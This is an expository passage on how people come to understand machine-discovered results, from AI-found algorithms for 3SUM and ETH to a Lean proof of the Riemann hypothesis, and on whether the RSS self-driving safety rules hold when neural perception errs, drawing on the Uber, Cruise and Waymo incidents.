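Anyone who knows the programming language can read any of these programs, but there may be too many to read. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that AlphaEvolve can run for days and produce tens of thousands of programs, often thousands of lines long. Its interface lets users sort programs by score, follow their ancestry and read AI-generated summaries of their strategies. These summaries, like other explanations from language models, can be plausible but not faithful to the code, so users may still have to read the code itself.

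Even a readable program may not explain its result. The usual way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices (tables of numbers) takes 64 multiplications, and a method Volker Strassen found in 1969 takes 49. AlphaEvolve found a way to do it with 48 when the entries are complex numbers, which *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) calls its most striking achievement. The code it evolved searches for suitable coefficients. Reading that code shows how the coefficients were found, and multiplying everything out confirms that they work, but neither explains why 48 multiplications are enough, and no explanation seems to be known.

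According to *Evaluating Frontier LLMs on PhD-Level Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), people who use AlphaEvolve usually check the numbers and then reconstruct the missing arguments.

### An algorithm that people learned from

People understood another machine-discovered method for multiplying matrices much better. It came out of work on 3SUM, the problem of deciding whether any three of n numbers add up to zero. The textbook method takes about n² steps, and many results in computer science assumed that no method was substantially faster. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) refutes this assumption with a method that takes about n^1.9992 steps. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, found the underlying algorithm in a session without human input.

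Claude's algorithm computes selected entries of a matrix product without computing the rest. Alman and Vassilevska Williams present it as a modification of a 1982 algorithm by Coppersmith, which uses an identity that Schönhage published in 1981. They had tried a similar approach with other identities and failed. After studying Claude's algorithm, they could say what made Schönhage's identity suitable, including how different entries share intermediate products. They also replaced one part of Claude's argument with other researchers' published results, and extended the algorithm to answer queries not known in advance.

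By 14 October, Karingula and Lovett (2026), in *A simplified proof of polynomial improvements for 3SUM and APSP*, had reduced the central idea to a rule that a reader can check with school algebra. To calculate p₁q₁ + p₂q₂, set p₃ = 0 and q₃ = −q₁ − q₂. Then, for any values of the x's and y's:

p₁q₁ + p₂q₂ = Σⱼ [(x₁ + pⱼ)(yⱼ + qⱼ) + (x₂ − pⱼ)yⱼ] − (x₁ + x₂)(y₁ + y₂ + y₃)

The sum runs over j = 1, 2 and 3. Suppose the p's are 2 and 3, the q's are 4 and 5, and every x and y is 1. The six products in the sum are 15, −1, 24, −2, −8 and 1, which add up to 29. Subtracting 2 × 3 = 6 leaves 23, which equals 2 × 4 + 3 × 5.

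This replaces two multiplications with seven, but the x's and y's can be anything, so Karingula and Lovett choose them to make each of the six products also help calculate other entries. If each product is used for k entries, the average is 1 + 6/k multiplications per entry. With k = 81, that is about 1.07 instead of 2, and repeating the rule on larger matrices compounds the reduction. In the rest of the argument, they count how many products the selected entries need, then use known results to connect matrices to 3SUM.

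Karingula and Lovett's simplified version saves less time than the original. AI agents helped them by exploring alternative proofs, and they used ChatGPT and Codex to refine the text.

### Simplicity at the expense of strength

Theorists made the same trade in late October, when machine-discovered algorithms released by OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the *exponential time hypothesis*. In the logic puzzle 3-SAT, one has to satisfy a list of conditions by making each of n variables true or false. The hypothesis held that the time this takes in the worst case grows exponentially with n. The online archive that hosts Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) labels the paper "Primarily AI-generated text" and "Human understanding: some parts".

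Within days, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali posted follow-up proofs. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) praises both for aiming at simplicity instead of the best bounds, and recommends O'Donnell's to anyone who wants to understand the argument. A month later, Cook (2026) reported another simpler proof in *An elementary refutation of ETH*.

Reading a correct proof can also reveal something its authors left out. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider used the paper's own parameters to calculate when OpenAI's algorithm starts to differ from trying every possibility. Even the version with the best bound does so only for inputs with at least 2^131071 variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store. This doesn't affect the theorem, which concerns behavior as n grows without limit. But a reader who knew only that Lean had accepted the proof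 might well have expected a faster program.

### Seventeen million lines

The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, holds that all the zeros of a certain function, apart from a well-understood set, lie on a single line. The function encodes how the prime numbers are distributed. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) records that it consisted of 17 million lines of Lean in 175,187 files. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Alpöge released no paper in ordinary language. He later joked that he had aimed for maximum length because he couldn't produce anything readable anyway.

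The proof of the Riemann Hypothesis is correct. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, reports that dozens of people compiled the files within a day and several independent programs checked every step. Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis, which is part of Lean's standard library, Mathlib. By contrast, Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) notes that the statement of another machine-checked theorem, the classification of finite simple groups, depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions.

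Checking the proof did not explain it. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true."

Much of the proof's length had little to do with its new ideas. Jay (2026), in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行*, reports that the final argument takes up only 6.6% of the proof. The rest builds the tools for that argument, including established mathematics that Mathlib lacked. Only one of the original files contained comments, so readers had little help telling the tools from the argument.

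Deleting unused code did not help much. One project found that it could remove at most about 8%, and its shortened version never compiled. Other edits by the Lean community brought the total down by about a fifth, according to Dehaye (2026), in *News from the front lines of AI disruption*. Then, on 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, published a complete rewrite, *grh-lean*, in two editions:

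| Version | Lines of code | Intended for |
|---|---|---|
| Original | About 17 million | Checking |
| Readable edition | About 300,000 | Human readers |
| Compact edition | About 76,000 | Minimum length |

The readable edition is about four times as long as the compact one, excluding comments, but it has a clearer structure and a navigation guide. A score based on shortness would therefore rate the compact edition higher, though the readable one is better for a human reader. Length still matters when the differences are this large, because nobody could read the original's 17 million lines. The original also took 21 hours to compile on a powerful machine, while the compact edition takes an hour or two on an ordinary one.

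Dehaye, who has worked on the Riemann zeta function, did not find the proof elegant even after the rewrite. He reports that more than 2,000 further edits in the next two days barely changed its length, and concludes that making it any shorter will take a larger step.

### From a checked proof to an explanation

An unreadable formal proof matters less when a readable proof already exists. Anthropic reports that Claude wrote 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days while formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem, and that the code is not yet in a form Mathlib would accept. But Claude was following a published proof, so mathematicians can read that instead. For the Riemann hypothesis, mathematicians had to work backwards from the code.

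*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) divides the argument into 14 named components and gives an outline short enough to retell here. The hardest part uses arithmetic to show that a certain weighted sum over the primes stays below a bound throughout long stretches of numbers, which can start arbitrarily late. If the zeta function had a zero to the right of the critical line, the sum would exceed that bound somewhere in such a stretch. So there are no zeros on the right, and a known symmetry then rules out zeros on the left.

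The last two steps use familiar methods, so a number theorist can follow them without reading Lean. The ceiling is the obstacle because its arithmetic draws on several large theories, including Galois representations and long chains of theta lifts. In the 3SUM paper, by contrast, the link to earlier work was mainly one identity and some published results that readers could take on trust. Zador reports in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof* that, as far as mathematicians can tell, the proof needed no new kind of mathematics. That should help specialists, but few people are likely to know all the theories involved.

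The first explanations for human readers reflect this difference. Rubinstein's 265-page draft guide, written with help from Claude, Codex and Gemini, derives the Riemann hypothesis from the ceiling and works through the simplest case in full. It then reduces the ceiling to thirteen hypotheses but proves none of them outright. *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026) gives a shorter derivation but also leaves the key arithmetic bound unproved.

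In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, De Toffoli and Duede argue that an argument should count as a proof only if people can share it, understand it and gain insight from it. That seems too strict, since anyone who needs the theorem can now rely on it without understanding why it is true. But they are right that understanding is missing. The mathematician Terence Tao, whom McBurnett also quotes, wants his field to give less credit for solving a problem first and more for "proof digestion", which includes finding a result's "right proof rather than its first proof". That work has only begun for the Riemann hypothesis, and anyone who wants to see why it is true still has to consult the Lean code.

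## Driving-safety rules that depend on learned perception

A safety rule for a self-driving car can be simple enough for anyone who remembers school physics to understand. It is still hard to be sure that the car obeys the rule on the road, because a neural network supplies some of the numbers the rule uses.

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, proposed a well-known set of driving-safety rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). All three worked at Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance and self-driving systems. They describe RSS as "interpretable, explainable" and give a practical reason: "if an autonomous vehicle kills someone, we need to know the reason."

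They also doubt that driving statistics can establish safety. They set a target of one death per billion hours of driving, a thousandth of the rate for human drivers. Testing a car against it would take roughly thirty billion miles, and engineers would have to repeat the test after every change to the software.

RSS turns four common-sense rules into mathematics: keep a safe distance from the car in front, leave room at the sides, do not insist on your right of way, and be careful where you cannot see. The first rule gives this minimum following distance:

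d = v_r·ρ + ½aρ² + (v_r + ρa)²/(2b_min) − v_f²/(2b_max), or zero if this is negative

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| v_r | Speed of the rear car | 20 m/s |
| v_f | Speed of the front car | 20 m/s |
| ρ | Response time of the rear car | 0.5 s |
| a | The most the rear car might accelerate during that time | 2 m/s² |
| b_min | The least the rear car will brake afterwards | 4 m/s² |
| b_max | The hardest the front car might brake | 8 m/s² |

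The formula describes a bad case in which the front car brakes as hard as anyone could reasonably expect, while the rear car speeds up for half a second and then brakes only moderately. In the example, the rear car covers 10.25 m before it starts to brake and another 55.1 m before it stops. The front car travels 25 m while stopping, so the rear car needs a gap of 10.25 + 55.1 − 25 = 40.4 m.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car that responds as RSS requires to every dangerous situation will never be responsible for an accident, though other cars can still hit it. The proof works one moment at a time. No collision can happen while the distances are safe, and if they become unsafe, the required braking prevents any collision that would be the car's fault.

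### When the front end reports the wrong speed

Engineers or regulators choose the response time and the acceleration and braking limits, and a car can measure its own speed fairly directly. The neural front end has to estimate the front car's speed and distance. Suppose it reports a speed of 20 m/s when the true speed is 15 m/s. At 15 m/s, the front car needs only 14.1 m to stop, so the rear car should stay 51.3 m behind. It stays only 40.4 m behind, and the trace correctly records that this satisfies the rule for the reported speed, although the car is about 11 m too close. If the bad case happened, the rear car would hit the front car at about 9 m/s, or 34 km/h.

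Other errors have similar effects:

| On the road | Reported by the front end | Distance the car keeps | Distance it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car at 20 m/s | Car at 20 m/s | 40.4 m | 40.4 m |
| Car at 15 m/s | Car at 20 m/s | 40.4 m | 51.3 m |
| Stationary car | Car at 20 m/s | 40.4 m | 65.4 m |
| Stationary car | Nothing | No minimum | 65.4 m |
| Nothing | Stationary car | 65.4 m | No minimum |

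The fourth row is the worst case because RSS compares the car only with road users that have been detected. If an object is missed, there is no comparison, and the trace contains no line to check. A front end that had learned to label pedestrians as red lights would cause the same gap in any rule about pedestrians. In the last row, the car may brake for no reason, which is annoying and could be dangerous on a fast road.

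None of this contradicts the theorem, which concerns real distances. A car that misjudges those distances does not respond as the theorem requires, so the guarantee does not apply to it. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues claim a complete guarantee only for planning. They treat sensing separately and develop their driving policy while temporarily assuming that the car perceives its surroundings perfectly.

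RSS does include a rule for things the car cannot see. Suppose a child might run out from behind a parked car that is x metres to the side. The rule assumes the worst about where the child is and gives this maximum speed:

v = b_min × (−ρ + √(ρ² + 2x/b_min))

With the values above and a parked car 5 m to the side, the limit is 4.6 m/s, or about 17 km/h. At 2 m it is about 9 km/h. Below the limit, the car can brake early enough that, under RSS, it would not be responsible for a collision. The rule works because the car detects that the parked vehicle blocks its view. It does not help when the front end fails to detect a child standing in full view.

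### Independent sensing channels

One way to protect a rule from perception errors is to use two separate perception systems. Mobileye builds one that uses only cameras and another that uses radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light). According to the company, the chance that both miss an object is the product of their separate chances. By that calculation, if each misses 1 object in 10,000, both would miss 1 in 100 million.

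This approach would also require much less test data. Engineers can check a miss rate of 1 in 10,000 with a fairly small set of labelled objects and never need to measure a rate of 1 in 100 million directly. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues estimate that their version needs about 100,000 hours of recorded driving rather than a billion.

Multiplying the two systems' miss rates is valid only if the systems fail independently. Suppose that each system misses 1 object in 10,000, and that 1% of those misses have a shared cause, such as heavy spray or an object that was in neither system's training data. Both systems would then miss about 1 object in a million, a hundred times more than the product suggests. Testing each system separately does not show whether their misses coincide. Mobileye says only that separate sensors *increase* independence.

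The car also has to react when either system reports something, because otherwise the second system would not make up for the first one's misses. As a result, the car reacts to the false alarms of both.

### Margins for error

Another approach is to allow for errors in the front end's estimates. If engineers know that its speed estimates are never off by more than 5 m/s, the car can subtract 5 m/s from each one before applying the formula. A reported speed of 20 m/s then leads to a gap of 51.3 m, which is safe even if the front car is actually travelling at 15 m/s. However, the car then leaves a longer gap behind every vehicle, including those whose speed the front end judged correctly.

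This works only if the limit on the error is right, and a limit measured in sunshine may not hold in fog. A margin on speed also doesn't help when the front end misses a car completely.

Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Control Analysis and Design for Autonomous Vehicles Subject to Imperfect AI-Based Perception*, account for missed objects by describing the perception system's errors rather than its inner workings. In their model, detection switches on and off at random at known rates, and random noise affects each measurement. They derive a condition under which the car stays under control and an upper limit on how far it strays from its target, such as the right following distance.

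This makes it possible to analyse the car's behaviour without understanding the network, but the limit applies to the average squared deviation, so a car could satisfy it and still come much too close on rare occasions. The analysis also assumes that the noise follows a bell curve and that engineers know how often detections drop out. These assumptions don't hold for a network that consistently fails to detect one kind of vehicle.

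### Perception contracts

A *perception contract* specifies, for each true situation, the range of reports that the front end might produce. The front end's reports must always fall within that range (*conformance*), and the car must stay safe whichever report in the range it receives.

While driving, the car has the opposite problem, because it has the report but not the true situation. In *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026) therefore use the contract in reverse, to find which true situations could have produced the report. For example, if the front end reports a car 50 m ahead, and the contract allows this report for any true distance from 38 to 55 m, their method controls the car as if the distance were 38 m, the most dangerous possibility.

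They tested this in a driving simulator, with a car that had to stay in its lane and keep its distance from the car in front. It used the RSS formula for emergency braking. Three roads, six kinds of weather and three steering methods made 54 scenarios:

| Source of the car's information | Safe scenarios out of 54 |
|---|---|
| True positions from the simulator | 54 |
| Neural networks | 9 |
| Neural networks with the correction | 42 |

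The first two rows are unusually direct evidence that the networks' errors caused the 45 failures, because the roads and controllers were the same in both. All the failures happened in fog and rain, and the only safe scenarios were the nine with clear skies. Miao and colleagues chose the bad weather because it made the networks fail, so the result doesn't show how often such failures happen on real roads.

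The correction preserved safety in 33 of the 45 scenarios (73%) and made the journeys only 2.8% longer on average. Miao and colleagues also prove that the corrected car always stays safe if the front end conforms to the contract. In the other 12 scenarios, the front end did not conform. The contract came from another neural network, which they trained on 5,000 examples to predict the possible true situations. Its predictions included the true situation in only 91.2% of test cases. The safety proof therefore depends on a second network being right about the errors of the first. It also depends on experts having listed the conditions that matter, such as fog and rain.

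Nine of the 12 failures occurred with one steering method, and another method had none. The same networks and kind of correction can evidently be safe with one controller and unsafe with another, so a front end's error rate alone does not determine how dangerous it is.

### The death of Elaine Herzberg

Real accidents are harder to diagnose than simulated ones because nobody can replay them with perfect perception. The cars in the cases below may not have used RSS, but we can still ask whether the fault was in a car's information about the road or in its response to that information.

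On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the car was travelling at 45 mph (20 m/s) and detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. It was then more than 100 m away and could have stopped in about 65 m, even with the cautious braking figures from the RSS example.

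The software tracked an object until the crash but never classified it as a pedestrian or correctly predicted its path. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2019) reports that the classification changed several times. According to *Blind Spot*, an account of the crash, each change reset the record of the pedestrian's movement, so the software did not detect that she was moving into the car's path. It treated her as a stationary obstacle and planned to steer around her.

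The software detected the pedestrian as an object but assigned it the wrong label and the wrong motion. WUNC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian* (2019) reports that the car already combined radar, lidar and cameras, so more sensors would not necessarily have helped. Mobileye's design differs in using two separate systems, but both could have detected the pedestrian and still misjudged where she was going.

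The response also failed. When the software finally determined that a collision was imminent, avoiding it would have taken harder braking than Uber allowed. Uber's design did not allow emergency braking just to soften the impact and relied on the human operator instead. Uber had also switched off Volvo's built-in emergency braking. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's distraction by her phone, and it listed Uber's inadequate safety culture among the contributing factors. Better perception or an attentive operator could have prevented the crash, and a better braking rule might at least have made it less severe. Uber told investigators that its revised software would have identified Herzberg correctly and begun braking more than four seconds before the impact, which suggests that most of the lost time was due to perception.

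### The Cruise dragging

In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The Cruise car braked but still hit her, then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. Cruise later told the US road-safety regulator that its software had misperceived the impact as a side collision and had therefore tried to move the car out of traffic.

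Pulling over after a minor knock from the side is a sensible rule, so the main fault was the wrong symbol, "side collision". A rule that the car must never move with a person underneath it would have helped only if the software had a symbol for a person under the car and that symbol had been on.

### Waymo's closed freeway lanes

In 2026, cars operated by Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, repeatedly drove into closed freeway lanes. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* says that the software "failed to recognize" closures and construction zones. The cars may still have detected the cones.

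Waymo's recall report to the regulator NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), is less definite. It covers 3,871 cars and lists 13 events. In April, six cars in Phoenix drove past signs for closed ramps, which the report says they "did not recognize". In May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes. For these, the report gives two possible reasons, joined by "and/or": the software gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or it failed to recognise the construction zone. Waymo left the form's space for the cause of the defect blank.

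If the Bay Area cars recognised the construction zone but prioritised another hazard, they had the correct symbol but ranked the hazards wrongly. If they did not recognise the zone, the symbol was missing. The software update does not show which fault occurred, because it improved recognition, changed the priorities and made cars slow down when they might be in a construction zone.

Waymo began to resume freeway driving on 25 June, but Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports eight more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and another three on 9 November. California then barred Waymo from its freeways, the company stopped freeway trips nationwide, and a new recall covered all 4,488 of its cars. Wilkins (2026), in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*, quotes a description of the defect as "improperly recognizing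 and failing to avoid" closed lanes, which again includes both perception and response. Waymo was still working on a remedy in late November. It reported no collisions or injuries from the incidents.

Other Waymo recalls point more clearly to a fault in how the cars responded to what they detected. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes cars on faster roads that detected a flooded lane and slowed down but did not stop. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes cars that had stopped or were stopping for a school bus, then drove on while its red lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out. These cars had probably recognised the bus, since they had at least begun to stop for it.

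Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) describes a second recall in November 2026. A car followed a police officer's directions at an intersection, something then temporarily blocked the officer from view, and a collision followed. The brief description does not establish why the collision happened. The software may have stopped applying the officer's directions when it could no longer see the officer. That would be partly a fault in the rules, since a human driver would remember the officer.

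### Is perception the larger risk?

These recalls suggest that better perception alone would not make driverless cars safe. Popov, Strigini and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* that failures of the driving policy, the part that decides how to respond, can matter much more than failures of perception.

They built a mathematical model of a car that moves at random between eight situations, depending on whether it is driving fast or slowly, is at an intersection, and needs to brake for a hazard. They estimated how often these situations follow one another from recordings of human drivers. The model then gives the probability of an accident within 9,100 hours, or about a year of non-stop driving:

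| Assumption | Serious accident | Minor accident |
|---|---|---|
| Perception overlooks 1 hazard in 1,000, and the policy is perfect | 0.1% | 0.12% |
| Perception is perfect, and the policy fails at a rate of 1 in 100,000 per hour | 1.2% | Just over 2% |

When both perception and the policy could fail, changing the quality of perception barely affected the results, which fell into two clear groups depending on the policy's failure rate.

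The comparison depends heavily on the assumed numbers. Popov and colleagues acknowledge that one figure is a probability per hazard and the other a rate over time, so there is no basis for treating 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000 as equivalent. They also call their perception figures "very optimistic". In the model, the risk of an accident rises roughly in proportion to the share of hazards that perception overlooks. If it overlooked 1 hazard in 100, the chance of a serious accident would be about 1%, nearly as high as with the faulty policy.

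In the model, overlooked hazards are also fairly harmless. In the perception experiment, the car always notices the hazard after a short delay, and no accident can happen before then. Drivers in the recordings braked so often that a car would face at least one hazard a minute. At that rate, a car that overlooks 1 in 1,000 hazards should overlook hundreds in 9,100 hours, yet its total chance of an accident is only about 0.2%. Herzberg's death shows that a late or wrong detection can be much more dangerous than the model assumes.

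If Popov and colleagues are right, though, their result supports rules like RSS. They count safety monitors, which check a car's decisions against such rules, as part of the driving policy. Mobileye intends RSS to keep the policy from causing any accidents. A rule that came close to this goal would remove the larger of the two risks in the model, even if it did nothing about perception.

Waymo's record is another reason not to give individual failures too much weight. The company's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles, which Fortune reported in November 2026, found 82% fewer injury crashes than for comparable human drivers. Rivers cites a company figure of 95% fewer serious crashes. Waymo did the analysis itself, but a difference this large would be unlikely if its front end often missed cars and pedestrians at dangerous moments.

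This is evidence that the cars are safe, but it doesn't show that anyone understands them. A passenger may reasonably care only about safety. However, crash statistics can miss a fault that has not yet hurt anyone, such as driving into a closed lane, and they don't show which part of the software needs to change. The 270 million miles are also less than a hundredth of the thirty billion that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues think their target would require.

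### What investigators gain from a readable rule

Readable rules are probably most useful after something has gone wrong. Mobileye points out that two people will normally agree on whether there was a car ahead, but may disagree about whether it was reasonable to pull out in front of it. RSS replaces the second question with a calculation. For each collision, it defines a *blame time*, the last moment before the distances became unsafe. A road user is responsible if they did not respond properly after that moment.

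Suppose a car with RSS runs into the one in front. Its log shows a gap of 42 m, an estimated speed of 20 m/s for the front car and a required distance of 40.4 m, so the rule did not require it to brake. The front car's own recorder shows that it was doing 15 m/s. An investigator who puts 15 m/s into the formula gets a required distance of 51.3 m and can conclude that the rule was adequate and the speed estimate was wrong. If the log had contained the correct speed and the car had still kept only 42 m, the fault would be in the planning software. If the log had contained no front car, the fault would be in the perception system, which failed to detect it.

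If a network turned camera images directly into steering and braking, investigators would not have these intermediate values to compare with the road. They would know that the car failed to brake, but would need experiments to find out whether it had misjudged the speed or responded badly to a correct estimate.

The comparison needs the logged values and an independent record of what was there. Because the NTSB had both, it could establish that Uber's software had detected Herzberg but never classified her correctly. In Waymo's case, a log of whether "construction zone" was on as each car passed the cones could show which half of the "and/or" was true, but the June recall report does not include one.
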